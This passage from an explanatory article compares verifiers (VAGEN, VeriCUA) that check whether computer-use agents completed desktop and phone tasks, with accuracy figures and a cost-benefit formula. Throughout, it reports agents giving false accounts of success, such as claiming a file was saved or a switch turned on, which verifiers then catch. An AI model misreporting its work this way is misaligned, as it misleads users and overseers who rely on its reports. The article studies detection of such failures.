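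The screenshot could have looked the same if the click had worked, so a verifier that saw only the recording would have had to guess or withhold judgement. Cui and colleagues' verifier, VAGEN, could also use the computer, so it reopened the panel, found the switch still off, and confirmed this with several text commands.

The verifier VAGEN starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, then examines earlier screenshots if necessary, and inspects the machine only if it still can't tell whether the task is done. On 361 desktop tasks attempted by Claude Sonnet 4.5, VAGEN's verdicts matched human judgement 92.9% of the time, compared with 84.7% for the best judge that used only the recording. By a rough calculation from the published figures, VAGEN accepted about one in nine of the failed runs, and the other judge about one in four. Measured against the benchmark's automatic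 checks, VAGEN's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 78.5% without the tools for inspecting the machine. This is better evidence for live inspection than the comparison with the other judge, because the rest of the verifier stayed the same.

In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) go further by letting their verifier use the agent's final message to decide where to look, but not as proof. The verifier can confirm a requirement from a lasting record, such as a file or database entry, but it needs two separate checks that contradict the requirement to reject it. If the evidence is insufficient, it gives no verdict.

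The table compares its false-positive rates with those of two simpler checks. The screenshot judge received only the instruction and the final screen, which is roughly what a user gets. The generated program was a script that a model wrote for each task and ran once on the machine.

| Test environment | Screenshot judge | Generated program | VeriCUA | Runs on which VeriCUA gave a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
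| AndroidWorld (phone tasks) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

VeriCUA accepted fewer failed runs partly because it could return no verdict, which the table counts as a rejection. When it did give a verdict, it was right 89 to 95% of the time. VeriCUA rejected about 80% of the agent's false reports of success. Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of its 28 false acceptances on OSWorld to mistakes in the benchmark's own checker. Without those, the false-positive rate there would be about 5%.

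Access to stored data mainly let VeriCUA reach a verdict on more runs. On AndroidWorld, it decided 45% of runs when it could inspect only the screen and 82% when it could also read files and databases. It wrongly accepted 3 of 41 failed runs in both cases. In one successful run, only the media player's database showed that the agent had queued the songs in the right order, and both simpler checks wrongly marked the run as failed.

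For the missing PDF, a program could check whether the file exists. A verifier usually can't read an online shop's database, but it can reload the order page, which would also expose most forged success messages. A verifier that can operate the machine might delete a file or change a setting, so VeriCUA uses a fixed list of read-only tools. This seems safer than just telling a model not to change anything.

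### When the verifier expects what the agent expects

Checking can help even when the verifier runs on the same model as the agent, although the model may repeat its own mistake. In Sun and colleagues' live tests, both ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The verifier had evidence that the agent had never collected, and it rejected most false reports.

Cui and colleagues' results allow a rough test of whether a verifier does better when it uses a different model from the agent. On runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, VAGEN was right 83.1% of the time when it also used Claude and 82.0% when it used Gemini 3 Flash. On runs by another agent, UI-TARS, it was right 85.0% of the time with Claude and 84.4% with Gemini. If sharing a model had done much harm, Claude's lead over Gemini should have been smaller on Claude's own runs, but it was slightly larger (1.1 points compared with 0.6). However, these differences in overall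 accuracy are small, and models from different companies may share many expectations. A direct test would compare how many false success reports each verifier accepts from each agent.

The agent's written account can also pass its expectations to the verifier, so VAGEN's summary leaves out the agent's plans and intentions. Summarizing raised accuracy from 82.8% to 85.0% on runs by UI-TARS, the weaker agent, but by only 0.3 points on Claude's runs. The summary still includes the agent's descriptions of the screen, so a false statement such as "the file is now saved" could still reach the verifier.

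Reading the files doesn't help if the verifier misunderstands the instruction in the same way as the agent. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. Both simpler checks accepted the run, while VeriCUA found the extra clips and rejected it. But VeriCUA's instructions already included the rule that "take one video" means exactly one. The example shows that checking stored files can help, but not that the model would have applied the strict interpretation without that rule.

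### When a check is worth its cost

The Universal Verifier needed 65 model calls to judge one typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria. Most of these calls only rated the screenshots, so they could run in parallel on a smaller model. VeriCUA took about 97 seconds per phone task. VAGEN needed an average of 17 steps to check desktop tasks that had taken the agent 28 steps.

Wrong rejections add to the cost. If the user would otherwise not check at all, the average benefit per run is

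benefit = share failed × share of failures caught × harm of an unnoticed failure − share successful × share wrongly rejected × cost of a needless review − cost of the check.

At the Browserbase rates, the Universal Verifier catches 92% of failures and wrongly rejects 31% of successes. If the check itself costs almost nothing and the agent fails half the time, checking is worthwhile whenever an unnoticed failure does more than about a third as much harm as a needless review. If the agent fails only 5% of the time, an unnoticed failure has to do more than six times as much harm as a needless review. As agents improve, a verifier that rejects too many successes becomes a nuisance on routine tasks, and users may start to ignore it.

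If the software rejects an agent's claim and automatically repeats a task that had succeeded, it may place a second order or send the same payment twice. It would be safer to tell the user which requirement lacks evidence and where to look, such as the folder that should contain the PDF.
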